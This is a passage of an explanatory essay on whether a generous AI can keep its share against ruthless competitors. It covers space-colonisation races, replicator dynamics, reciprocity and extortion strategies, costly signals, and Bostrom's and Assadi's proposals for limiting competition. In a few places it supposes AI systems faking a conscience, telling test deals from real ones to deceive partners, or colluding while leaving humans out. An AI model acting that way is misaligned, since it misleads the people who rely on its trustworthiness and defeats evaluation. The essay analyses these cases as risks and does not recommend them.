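A patient giver needs the contest to end at some point. In 2012 Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future and AI, described a contest that ends for physical reasons. Two neighbouring civilisations begin to settle an otherwise empty universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If the Locusts were certain to take nearly everything, little of the universe would ever contain anything worthwhile.

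Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies within range and only then start building happy worlds. Both sides would send out probes that land, build more probes and send those onwards. Each probe needs an AI and enormous libraries of star maps and engineering knowledge. Instructions to build happy worlds later might add a billionth to its stored data, and data storage is only a small part of a probe's mass. Shulman puts the loss of speed at perhaps one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, and chance differences in the spacing of stars would matter far more. In the growth model, a giver that grew one part in a trillion more slowly than its rival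 would take about 50 trillion years for its share to fall from a half to a hundredth.

The Eudaimonians must also still want happy worlds when the time comes. A probe's instructions could mutate when copied, but the probe can compare several copies and use error-correcting codes to repair damage. Shulman expects this to make serious mutations many orders of magnitude rarer than in biology.

His case also depends on there being a limit to how far probes can spread. Because the universe is expanding, most galaxies are receding too fast for any probe to catch, and only those within some billions of light years can be reached. If there were stars to settle forever in every direction, any penalty would eventually be fatal, because the faster probes would get ahead of the slower ones and enclose them.

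Shulman's figure of one part in a trillion is a guess, and the margin for error is large but limited. He considers civilisations that start ten light years apart. The Locusts can begin to cut the Eudaimonians off once their lead exceeds that distance. Over ten billion light years, this would happen if the Eudaimonians were slower by one part in a billion, a thousand times Shulman's figure. If they gave up a millionth of their speed to be kind along the way, the Locusts could cut them off after about ten million light years. The Eudaimonians therefore have little room to act on their values during the race, even if they can preserve them.

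In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Robin Hanson models such a race. Colonists land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources and launch seeds towards other oases. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis, because nobody can enforce property rights against seeds that travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Eventually, the only colonists left at the leading edge are those who move at the highest average speed they can sustain. On average, only one seed from each oasis survives to settle a new one. In a later book chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson adds that these colonists would allow themselves few luxuries and would not care what became of an oasis after they left. In the extreme case, the region behind them would look like a forest after a wildfire. He gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants,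 which he considered good for a forecast a million years ahead.

Hanson largely agreed with Shulman. He replied that a group that controls much of the early frontier can end up with much of whatever nobody has burned, if it competes as aggressively as everyone else and uses an oasis for other purposes only once the frontier has moved too far ahead for it to matter. He added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. He also pointed Shulman to the chapter's passage about colonists who stay behind. Competition selects only weakly against leaving a few settlers at each oasis. Since Hanson assumes that defending an oasis takes far fewer resources than conquering one, those settlers' descendants would determine what the region was like long after the frontier had passed.

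This leaves room for generosity, but patience protects only the giver's share, not the total. The Eudaimonians would have to burn stars for speed along with the Locusts, at least until so little remained to be claimed that burning more gained them nothing. That room also depends on defence taking few resources. If the Locusts could conquer settled stars, the Eudaimonians could never safely turn from growth to happy worlds, because their neighbours would put everything into weapons. Shulman thought the distances between stars would give a good deal of protection. Where they did not, he suggested, a civilisation could at least spend its resources quickly.

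### Fanatics, hesitation and drifting values

In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) breaks Christiano's 2013 argument into three premises and disputes all of them: that the people who care most about the future will have the most influence over it, that their values are close to Christiano's own, and that a future shaped by people with such values would be good.

His main objection to the premise about values is that fanatics care about the future too. He uses the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory:

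dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄)

Here x_i is a group's share of the population, f_i is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the average rate. A group's share grows when the group spreads faster than average. In Crawford's example, far-sighted altruists start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, fanatics start at 0.2% and spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The altruists' share rises to just over 20% and then falls, while the fanatics' share keeps rising.

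The result follows from the rates of spread that Crawford chose. He concedes that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than altruists forever, but he thinks it equally implausible that altruists would always spread faster than every fanatical group. His historical examples, such as Nazism and Maoism, show that fanatical movements can spread very quickly in frightened societies. They are weaker evidence about the long run, since Nazi rule in Germany lasted only twelve years. But a patient giver still has a problem if fanatics only keep pace, because Christiano's argument includes no way for it to gain on them.

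Crawford also doubts that caring about the future brings influence over it. People who care about the long run have more reason to avoid drastic and irreversible steps, because they are more aware of what could go wrong and less certain that their present values are right. Others can change the future a great deal without caring about it, as he illustrates with Donald Trump's decision to take the United States out of the Paris climate agreement. That example shows that short-sighted people can have lasting effects, but not that they keep their power. The point about hesitation is stronger, because an AI that turns down a risky but profitable investment to avoid hurting others if it fails gives up profit now, however patient it is.

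Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety, raised a more practical doubt in reply to Christiano in 2013. He pointed out that the argument assumes people will build far-sighted systems with stable values before much more evolution takes place, that these systems will have the altruistic values people hold today, and that they can at least survive among competitors that lack foresight. Christiano accepted that he had not dealt with the short term. He thought it more likely than not that people would manage the transition, because everyone wants roughly the same outcome, but he would not put the chance at 90%. He added that a competitor unable to reason about the future seemed weak in the long run, unless it first won some irreversible victory such as killing everyone else.

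Dai doubted that everyone wanted the same thing. He said many AI researchers preferred to build "heuristic soup", a mixture of useful habits with no clear central goal. He also thought that any value-stable system people could build in time might be too inefficient to compete, even if it could survive without rivals.

Today's leading AI systems are closer to Dai's soup than to Shulman's probes. Anyone who has such a system's weights can copy them perfectly, but an engineer can't move its values unchanged into a better system, because they aren't stored separately and each new generation needs fresh training. A benevolent AI that wants its successors to share its values must either check every upgrade carefully, which takes time and money, or accept some risk of drift. A line of power-maximisers has less need to check, because selection weeds out descendants that lose interest in growth, but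 it doesn't weed out a benevolent AI's descendants that lose interest in giving. If one upgrade in a hundred lost the original values and nobody restored them, only about 37% of the benevolent AI's lines would still have them after a hundred upgrades.

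## The view that generosity can pay for itself

A patient giver keeps its share of resources by delaying its gifts. It wouldn't have to wait if giving brought in at least as much as it gave away. Biologists have had to explain why natural selection hasn't removed helpful animals, which are common, so they know a good deal about when helping leaves the helper no worse off. Many of their explanations involve conditional cooperation, which means helping those who help back or have a record of helping others, and withholding help from the rest.

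### The donation game

In the donation game, a player can give up *c* points to help another player, who then gains a larger number of points, *b*. Suppose *c* is 1 and *b* is 3. If both players help, each gains 2. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 3. If neither helps, both get nothing. Each player ends up 1 point better off by not helping, whatever the other does, but both do better when both help than when neither does.

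Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, shows why unconditional givers lose in a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If *i* of the *N* players are givers, the average payoffs are

giver: b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c

non-giver: bi/(N − 1)

With 50 givers among 100 players, givers have an average payoff of 0.48 and non-givers 1.52. The gap is about 1.03 however many givers there are, so selection removes givers until none remain. The average payoff across the population falls as givers disappear, from 2 when everybody gives to 0 when nobody does.

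When one player gives up c so that another gains b, the giver falls behind the average of the other players by c + b/(N − 1), where N is the number of players. In a large population, this gap is barely more than c. With two players, it is 4 if the giver gives up 1 and its rival receives 3. If the giver sent the same unit to a malaria charity, it would fall behind by only 1. A benevolent AI in a close contest therefore falls behind much less by being generous to bystanders than to its competitor.

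### Nowak's five rules

Nowak reviews five mechanisms that can reverse this result. Each works under a simple condition, which is easier to meet when the recipient gains much more from the help than the helper loses by giving it.

| Mechanism | Rule | What it requires when b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | r > c/b | Relatedness above 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity | w > c/b | A chance above 1/3 of meeting the same partner again |
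| Indirect reciprocity | q > c/b | A chance above 1/3 of knowing a partner's reputation |
| Network reciprocity | b/c > k | Fewer than three neighbours on average |
| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m | A maximum group size less than twice the number of groups |

In kin selection, a gene for helping relatives spreads if the relative's gain, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. This is Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist William Hamilton. Relatedness, *r*, is the probability that two individuals share a gene by descent, which is 1/2 for brothers and 1/8 for cousins. If the helper loses 1 and a brother gains 3, the gene spreads because half of 3 is 1.5, which is more than 1. The same help to a cousin would return only 0.375. The geneticist J.B.S. Haldane supposedly made the same point in a pub by offering to jump into a river for two brothers or eight cousins.

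Direct reciprocity can work between unrelated players if there is a good chance, *w*, that the same two will meet again. Suppose everyone helps a new partner and goes on helping until the partner refuses. Two such players each earn 2 per round for an average of 1/(1 − *w*) rounds, or 2/(1 − *w*) in total. A player who never helps gets 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperation holds out against such a player if 2/(1 − *w*) is greater than 3, so *w* must exceed one third.

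That is enough to protect cooperation once it exists, but getting it started is harder. A lone cooperator among players who never help loses 1 to each partner. By Nowak's stricter test for finite populations, selection favours the spread of a single reciprocator only if *w* exceeds three fifths. Nowak and Sigmund (2007) point out in *How Populations Cohere* that the basic rule gives future rounds the same weight as the present one. If players discount each later round by 10%, the chance of another meeting has to exceed 37%. Patience therefore helps here as well, but the partner must also be patient.

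Indirect reciprocity works through reputation, so it can work even if the same two players never meet twice. In a simple example, players help a partner unless they know that the partner refuses to help others. Helpers earn 2 per meeting with each other, while a player who never helps earns 3 from anyone who doesn't know its record and nothing from anyone who does. If partners know the record with probability *q*, that player averages 3(1 − *q*) per meeting, which is less than 2 when *q* exceeds one third.

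Reputation depends on a rule for judging people, and some plausible rules work badly. Nowak and Sigmund describe a calculation by Ohtsuki and Iwasa that covered 4,096 combinations of rules for judging and acting, of which only eight were stable and kept cooperation going. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found that selection leads to a rule under which players ruin their reputations by refusing to help a good player or by helping a bad one. Under this rule, an AI that was kind to everybody would lose its good reputation as soon as it helped a known cheat.

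Networks help cooperators when cooperators can cluster and give mostly to each other. In the model behind Nowak's rule, players deal only with their neighbours and tend to copy the successful ones. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3, cooperation can spread around a ring, where everybody has two neighbours, but not on a square grid, where everybody has four. An AI that serves thousands of customers has far more neighbours, so its generosity would need a much higher ratio to spread.

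Selection between groups favours cooperation because groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often, even though cheats do better inside any mixed group. With groups of up to 100 members, there must be more than 50 groups for selection to favour cooperation. Migration raises this threshold because cheats can move between groups. If each group accepts an average of one migrant in its lifetime, there must be more than 100 groups, and if it accepts two, no number of groups is enough. The rules for networks and groups assume weak selection, where payoffs have only a small effect on who spreads.

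### Mistakes and forgiveness

The donation game is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the example in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, each player gets €3 if both cooperate and €1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets €5 and the other gets nothing. In the iterated game, the same two players play repeatedly without knowing which round will be the last. If they knew, they would have a reason to defect in the last round, then in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

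The temptation to cheat is stronger at these payoffs than in the donation game. Players who cooperate until their partner's first defection can hold out against players who never cooperate only if the chance of another round is more than a half, compared with a third in the donation game.

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs for a tournament of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat, the simplest of the 14 entries, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. It also won a second tournament, against a field of 63. Axelrod and Hamilton's *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) used a model and the tournament results to argue that reciprocity can get started among players who don't cooperate and, once established, can resist invasion by other strategies. Axelrod attributed the success of strategies like tit-for-tat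 to four qualities, listed in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* as never defecting first, retaliating, forgiving and being easy to understand.

But in those tournaments, no player made a move by accident. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each then averages €2.50 a round instead of €3. A second mistake may restore cooperation, or it may leave both defecting at €1 each. In the long run they average €2.25, no better than two players who choose their moves by coin toss. In the donation game, such mistakes cut the average from 2 to 1.

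Generous tit-for-tat repairs the damage by always cooperating after a partner cooperates and sometimes cooperating after a partner defects. Nowak gives the probability of forgiving a defection as 1 − c/b, which is two thirds in the donation game with a benefit (b) of 3 and a cost (c) of 1. This is the highest probability at which a partner gains nothing by defecting. A partner that never helps receives help in two rounds out of three and averages 2 a round, the same as it would earn by cooperating.

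Forgiveness can also go too far over many generations. Nowak and Sigmund ran evolutionary tournaments with mistakes, starting from random strategies. Players that always defected took over quickly. A small cluster of players close to tit-for-tat then displaced them and soon gave way to generous tit-for-tat. Once there were no defectors left to punish, unconditional cooperators spread by random drift, which let the defectors return and restart the cycle. AIs that copied themselves exactly might avoid that drift, because a copy would keep the ability to retaliate even if it never used it.

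A strategy called win-stay, lose-shift interrupted these cycles for long periods and produced some of the most durable cooperation in these simulations. It repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, and two players using it recover from a mistake within a couple of rounds. But it also exploits unconditional cooperators. If it defects against one by accident and is not punished, it keeps defecting.

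### Extortion and generosity

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies for the iterated game that let one player fix a relationship between both players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. Some of these strategies are extortionate, and can ensure that the partner gets only half as much as the extortioner. The partner's best response is to always help, which in the donation game gives the partner 1.14 a round and the extortioner 2.29. Since a cooperator gets only 2 with another cooperator, extortion looks ideal for a less scrupulous rival.

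Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied what happens when such strategies compete in a population. They found that extortion does badly unless the population is very small, and that a generous relative of it does well. The generous player fixes this relationship:

2 − partner's payoff = χ × (2 − own payoff)

Here 2 is what each player earns from full cooperation, and χ is a number between 0 and 1. If χ is 0.5 and the generous player's average drops by 1, its partner's drops by only 0.5. The generous player can therefore at best draw with its partner.

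A generous strategy can still take over a population, because a player's success depends on its results against everyone it meets. With χ at a half, a generous player meeting someone who never helps will help in two rounds out of seven. The defector averages 0.86 and the generous player loses 0.29. But generous players earn 2 from each other, so in a population made up mostly of them, the defector does worse than they do. When defectors or extortioners become common, they mostly meet their own kind and earn nothing from those meetings.

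There are limits on how generous a player can be. Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if no challenger starting as a single copy has more than a 1/N chance of replacing it, which is the chance it would have by luck alone. For generous strategies of this type, under weak selection, the condition is

χ ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1)

χ must be at least 0.51 in a population of 100 and at least 0.8 in a population of three. In a population of two, no strategy of this type qualifies. Generous tit-for-tat at its most forgiving has a χ of 0, so it does not qualify. The successful players forgive much less and withdraw most of their help from a partner who never returns it.

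Computer simulations with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1 supported the mathematics. On average over 1,000 runs, populations of 100 that began with extortioners evolved towards generosity. Stewart and Plotkin then allowed every strategy that depends only on the previous round. In all but very small populations, the players spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance. In the smallest populations, extortioners were common and generous players almost absent.

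It is unclear what counts as a large population of AIs. Three companies might run millions of copies of their AIs between them. If each copy picks up habits from whichever others are doing well, the population is in the millions and generosity has a good chance. But the population is only three if each company sets one policy for all its copies and watches only the other two companies. The worst case for generosity is a population of two, as with the AIs in the lobby.

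People seem to dislike extortion enough to give up money to resist it. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, paired volunteers with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. People refused to cooperate fully with the extortioners, even though refusing reduced their own earnings. As a result, the extortioners earned less than the generous co-players, despite outscoring every person they played. A rival AI that cared only about its own earnings might cooperate fully with an extortioner.

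Other results are less favourable to generosity. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) reached the opposite conclusion in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* identifies a condition that matters a good deal for AI, in which the player who comes out ahead wins a bonus, such as a data centre that only one bidder can have. Outscoring the partner then has value in itself, and generous strategies give up that advantage. Even in large populations, the success of generous strategies may be temporary. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) found a cycle in which extortioners help to move a population from selfishness to more accommodating strategies, which other players can later undermine.

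### A visible conscience

Reciprocity rewards helpful behaviour, so a purely self-interested agent can gain as much from it as someone who cares about others. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) gave a reason why caring itself might benefit a person, using the example of blushing. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but someone known to blush has a great advantage in situations that require trust.

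Suppose an investor can lend an AI $100, which the AI will turn into $200. The AI could then repay $120 and keep $80, leaving both better off. But once it has the money, it would gain most by keeping everything, and an investor who expects this won't lend. If the investor can tell whether an AI would feel bound to repay, an AI that would gets the loan and makes $80, while a selfish one gets nothing. Repaying costs the honest AI $120, but it would never have had the money if it weren't disposed to repay.

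This can work between strangers who meet once. Matthijs van Veelen, who studies evolution and behaviour at the University of Amsterdam, has written about Frank's idea for Cambridge University Press. He thinks it explains human morality better than kinship or repeated meetings do. He argues that other primates also live among relatives and meet the same partners repeatedly, but humans depend much more on joint plans in which someone has to trust someone else first. The argument is plausible but hard to test against the alternatives, because human ancestors had relatives, neighbours and joint plans all at once.

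Commitment doesn't always produce kindness. A person known for taking revenge even when it hurts them may get better treatment than a reasonable person, and so might an AI. An AI that could fake a conscience would do better than one with a real conscience, since it would get the loan and keep all $200. Frank's argument therefore depends on a sign of conscience that is hard to fake. Blushing is hard to fake because people can't start or stop it at will.

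### Gifts as signals

A sign can also be hard to fake because it burdens the sender. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed this explanation for extravagances such as the peacock's tail, and *Evolution of costly signaling and partial cooperation* mentions generous donation among the human behaviours that researchers have explained in the same way. According to *Cooperating to show that you care*, a signal stays honest if sending it is worthwhile for honest signallers but not for dishonest ones, so a burden alone isn't enough. Philanthropy can show wealth because rich people can spare the money more easily, but a signal can also show a person's intentions.

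Suppose customers will trust a new AI business if it first gives 10 units to charity. An honest AI expects their trust to earn it 3 units a year for ten years. A swindler can take only 8 units before customers find out. The gift is profitable for the honest AI but not for the swindler, so customers are right to trust the giver. But a power-maximiser that planned to stay in business for ten years would make the same gift. The gift therefore shows customers that the AI is patient, which is useful to them, but not that it cares about anyone.

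It also doesn't matter much where the money goes. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* models people who contribute to a joint project and observers who use those contributions to decide whom to trust later. The conditions that keep contributions going don't depend on how much the project benefits others, and contributions can win trust even if they do no good at all. An AI could perhaps earn as much trust by building an expensive headquarters as by donating mosquito nets.

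Real observers may be more discriminating. In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022) let people spend money on helping others or on punishing wrongdoers. People spent more on both when watched. Observers preferred partners who had spent more, especially when the money went to helping. That gives useful gifts some advantage over other costly displays. However, the chance to be chosen as a partner had no clear effect on giving beyond that of being watched.

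### What AI systems gain and lose

An AI is fully related to its exact copies, so Hamilton's rule favours help between them whenever the recipient gains even slightly more than the helper loses. But competition between relatives can cancel these gains. If ten copies run ten vending machines in the same lobby and one sends a customer to another, a third may lose that customer. Copies gain more by cooperating against outsiders, but a rival's copies can do the same.

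The generous strategies in Stewart and Plotkin's study are most vulnerable to a challenger that exploits generous players while cooperating fully with its own kind. Humans find this difficult because they can't easily tell who shares their strategy. A line of AIs that could recognise its own copies might manage it.

Readable code could reveal whether an AI is trustworthy, much as blushing can in people. If two AIs could inspect each other's code before a deal, each could check whether the other would repay a favour, and code might even enforce the agreement. This is hard to achieve with today's leading systems because their behaviour comes from billions of weights, which nobody can yet interpret reliably enough to verify that a system is trustworthy. Owners also have a strong commercial reason to keep the weights secret. A partner could instead test an AI in thousands of trial deals, more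 than any human would tolerate, but this works only if the AI can't tell a trial from a real deal.

AIs could also have very good memories. One that recorded all its dealings and shared those records with others could raise the chance of knowing a stranger's reputation well above one third. *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014) links longer memories to more cooperation, particularly in games with few players. Long memory doesn't give cheats an advantage either, since Stewart and Plotkin's robust strategies use only the last round and still hold up against opponents that remember any number of rounds.

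A record is useful only if it stays attached to whoever earned it. A human swindler has to move to a new town to escape a bad record, but an AI may need only a new account. Suppose partners would know a cheat's record 60% of the time if it kept its name, and half of all cheats change their names after each fraud. Partners then recognise a cheat only 30% of the time, which is below the required third. The same problem can arise even if the name never changes, because a company might build up an AI's reputation for honesty and then replace it with a less honest version under the same name.

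Newcomers could be required to pay before others trust them. In the donation game, a cheat that changes its name after every meeting gets 3 per meeting, while an honest player gets 2. A charge of slightly more than 1 for each new name would remove that advantage in the long run. The charge could be an opening donation to charity, which would give costly signals a practical use among AIs. Honest newcomers would also have to pay, though only once, and those without money might never get started.

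Other signs of kindness require less sacrifice from an AI than from a person. A person who listens to a stranger's troubles for an hour gives up that hour, but an AI can listen to a million strangers at once. A developer can also train it to sound warm whether or not it cares. Partners would be wise to ignore its tone and judge it by what it gives up. Experiments with language models can show how far current systems follow these incentives, but not what future systems will be able to fake.

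### Help that nobody repays

Direct reciprocity requires both partners to be able to help each other. The malaria patients can't help the giver in return, so any return on gifts to them has to come from somebody else.

Reputation offers the best hope that generosity can pay for itself. Nowak observes that people give to charities that will never give them anything back, and that others may reward them for it. An AI could likewise win customers by paying for mosquito nets, if the customers hear about it and approve. Because the reward depends on their approval, the AI would gain less from helping unpopular people and nothing from secret gifts. Under stern judging, which counts helping someone with a bad reputation as bad, helping unpopular people could even harm the AI's own reputation.

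The reward also needn't match the amount a benevolent AI wants to give. Suppose donations reduce the giver's growth in the growth model by one percentage point a year, and the publicity restores 0.3 points. The giver grows at 9.3% while its rival grows at 10%. After 50 years it has 42% of the total, compared with 39% if nobody had noticed its gifts. After 500 years it has about 4%. It could stop the decline by giving only as much as the publicity pays for, but then customers' response to the publicity would determine how many children got nets.

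## The view that generosity needs limits on competition

If customers' approval earns a benevolent AI only part of what it gives away, the AI has to fund the rest itself and will fall behind a rival that gives nothing. Some writers conclude that generosity can last only if someone limits what rivals may do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004).

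### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom imagines a future economy of uploads, which are human minds copied from scanned brains and run on computers. Some uploads hire out more and more of their thinking, paying one specialist program to do arithmetic, another to find the right words, and eventually a third to run their personal lives. Others prefer to do these things themselves, but lose ground because they are less efficient. The resulting economy could be rich and intelligent and contain nobody who feels anything. In another of his scenarios, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work, because jokes, friendship and sport no longer help anyone compete.

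He calls agents that stay conscious and keep such interests "eudaemonic". He doesn't discuss charity, but his argument also applies to it, because giving, like pursuing those interests, uses resources that a rival would put into growth.

Such agents might die out, or they might keep everything they own while their share of the total shrinks, as happens to the steady giver in the growth model. Bostrom counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because the rivals take up space, sunlight and matter that these agents would have used for something worthwhile.

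He also doubts that showing off will preserve worthwhile activities. Lenders already check a borrower's bank statements instead of judging his wealth by his watch, and future agents might let auditors inspect them directly. This weakens the case for gifts as signals, since an AI certified as honest would no longer need to prove it by donating. But an auditor could also confirm that an AI has a real conscience, so easy auditing might favor scrupulous AIs even though it removes one of the rewards for generosity.

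Bostrom sees two possible solutions. One is to prevent pure growth-seekers from arising. Copying agents carefully is not enough, because an agent's values may also change as it learns or when somebody combines it with other agents. Some people alive today would also gladly make as many copies of themselves as they could. Preventing every such case might require a society in which nobody could experiment, and he thinks this solution could only play a supporting part.

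The other solution is to change the rules so that worthwhile ways of living also succeed. For this to work, the rules have to cover everyone. If one country taxes its growth-seekers to support its givers, it will grow more slowly than neighbours that don't, and the neighbours will eventually have more influence. Selection then happens among countries instead of among AIs. A country that expects this may drop the policy before it has lost anything.

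Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control the process. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a benevolent machine that nobody can resist, or even a shared moral code that includes its own enforcement. This broad definition makes the claim less drastic than it sounds, but also less informative, since almost anything able to restrain competition everywhere would count. He argues that nobody has good grounds for confidence that what people value will survive competition, but he doesn't predict that competition will remove it.

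### Remedies in the growth model

In the growth model, the giver grows at 9% a year and its rival at 10%. The proposed remedies affect these rates in quite different ways.

| Remedy | Giver's growth | Rival's growth | Giver's share after 50 years | Giver's share after 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 10% | 39% | 1% |
| Secure property rights | 9% | 10% | 39% | 1% |
| 10% tax on both AIs' earnings | 8.1% | 9% | 40% | 2% |
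| 10% tax that an AI can pay by donating | 9% | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% tax on the rival's earnings, paid to the giver | 9.5% | 9.5% | 50% | 50% |

A tax that treats both AIs alike slows them both and hardly changes the gap, if the giver keeps donating a tenth of what it has left. If the government spends the revenue on the malaria charity, however, the giver can stop donating. Both AIs then grow at 9%, and the charity gets two units in the first year instead of one.

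A tax on savers closes the gap between an AI that reinvests everything and one that gives, because it falls only on the first. Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to a ban, since a ban would also stop the useful work that growth-seekers do. But whoever collects the tax has to tell gifts from investments, and a rival could disguise an investment as a gift by donating to a foundation that buys its products. The rival could also spend some of its larger profits on getting the tax repealed.

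Generous people could subsidise kind AIs with their own money instead of relying on the tax, but Bostrom thinks they would give too little. A million people might all want such AIs to exist in the distant future, but each can see that their own contribution would make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else.

Secure property rights stop the rival from robbing the giver, which matters a lot if robbery is likely, but they don't change how fast either one grows. They also don't cover things that nobody owns yet, such as an unclaimed asteroid, which the faster grower will usually claim first. They protect the giver's share of resources only if everything has an owner, growth has stopped, and the giver donates only from its income.

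A ban on creating power-maximisers works as long as its enforcers miss none. At the model's rates, a power-maximiser starting with a hundredth of all resources would take about 500 years to reach half. One starting with a millionth would take about 1,500 years, or about 270 if AIs earned 100% a year. An imperfect ban would therefore still give enforcers time to find any they had missed.

The obvious way to protect a scrupulous AI is to outlaw the tactics it refuses to use. If lying to suppliers earns an AI one extra unit and inspectors catch one lie in five, a fine of more than five units makes lying unprofitable. Such a fine protects an honest AI against rivals that commit fraud, which courts know how to recognise, but it does little against manipulation that is legal or hard to see.

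Givers who hold most of the resources could also restrain a ruthless rival by spending some of them on obstruction. Suppose the givers hold 90 units and the rival holds 10, and each unit the givers spend on obstruction makes the rival lose one unit. Spending about 0.11 units in the first year, a little over 1% of their earnings, would hold the rival to the givers' own growth rate. If each side held 50 units, no amount of this spending would close the gap in growth rates, because both sides would lose equally. The givers therefore have to act while their majority is still large. Givers who began with 60% of resources and did nothing would be down to half after about 44 years.

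Hendrycks suggests that cooperative AIs might band together to stop defectors from exploiting them. Anthropologists have described similar behavior among hunter-gatherers, who gang up on would-be bullies. Hendrycks offers such alliances as one imperfect safeguard among several, alongside better training objectives, something like an artificial conscience, and human regulators. He compares these safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, which block the light if their holes are in different places.

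A coalition of AIs might react faster than human inspectors. But members that left the policing to others would grow slightly faster than members that did their part, so the coalition would have to punish shirkers as well. It would also need a reason to protect people. Hendrycks himself argues that AIs may cooperate with one another and leave humans out, so the coalition could stop AIs from cheating each other while doing nothing for the malaria patients.

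### Who could impose the limits

These remedies all need somebody to enforce them. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi of the Centre for the Governance of AI looks at where that power might come from. He worries about an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the example of early farmers, who were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers but tended to beat them in fights over land because farmland supported more people.

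He names three things that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. The third is an exception to the claim that only a singleton would be enough. If rivals could neither rob a generous AI nor crowd it out, it could ignore them without needing an authority to protect it, though it would have only what it already held.

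A world government could form by consent if countries gradually handed over power. Existing international bodies mostly can't use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can refuse to help a country with nuclear power if it decides the country is trying to build a bomb, but it can't make the country stop.

The alternative is conquest, which would probably require one power to get far ahead of the rest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi points out that a similar jump could take a country from 15% to roughly 95%. Even that might not be enough if the others had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which has them, has an economy about a twentieth the size of South Korea's but much more than a twentieth of its political influence. Conquest is also the route an AI with scruples would be least willing to take.

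Coordination can work without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the fishing grounds into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots and each moved along one spot a day, so everybody had a turn at the good ones. They watched one another and needed no outside police. Two vending-machine AIs could take turns at the spot next to the lifts in the same way.

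The fishers knew roughly what everyone else was doing, but rival powers often don't. A country may be unable to prove how strong it is without revealing something that would weaken it, such as where it keeps its missiles. Rivals also have trouble trusting each other's promises. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed territory accordingly. The division makes the stronger country even stronger, and nothing stops it from demanding more later. Likewise, if a rival accepted a cap on its growth after reaching 61% of all resources, nothing would stop it from breaking the agreement.

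Assadi considers some technical fixes, such as deposits that a country forfeits if it breaks a treaty, or robots that both sides build together to enforce one. As a reason for caution, he cites a 2015 programming contest that asked for innocent-looking software that would cheat in a nuclear disarmament inspection. The winning program could pass off an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so that a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Better technology might let AIs make promises they can't break, but it might also create better ways to cheat.

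Coordination is harder still when the parties want different things. Carlsmith says in his talk that two sides in an arms race can usually both gain by agreeing to stop, because neither wants the weapons for their own sake. An agent that likes building weapons lacks that reason to agree.

Assadi combines his three safeguards into a lower limit on the chance of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

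He doesn't give numbers for the probabilities, but someone who put each at a half would get one in eight. The formula assumes that competition is certain to decide the future if all three safeguards are missing, and that humanity doesn't die out or lose control to AIs first. Under those assumptions, anyone who dismisses the danger must be very confident that at least one safeguard will exist.

### A six-week delay

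AI developers already face a small version of this problem. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic nevertheless slowed down a little. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

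In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

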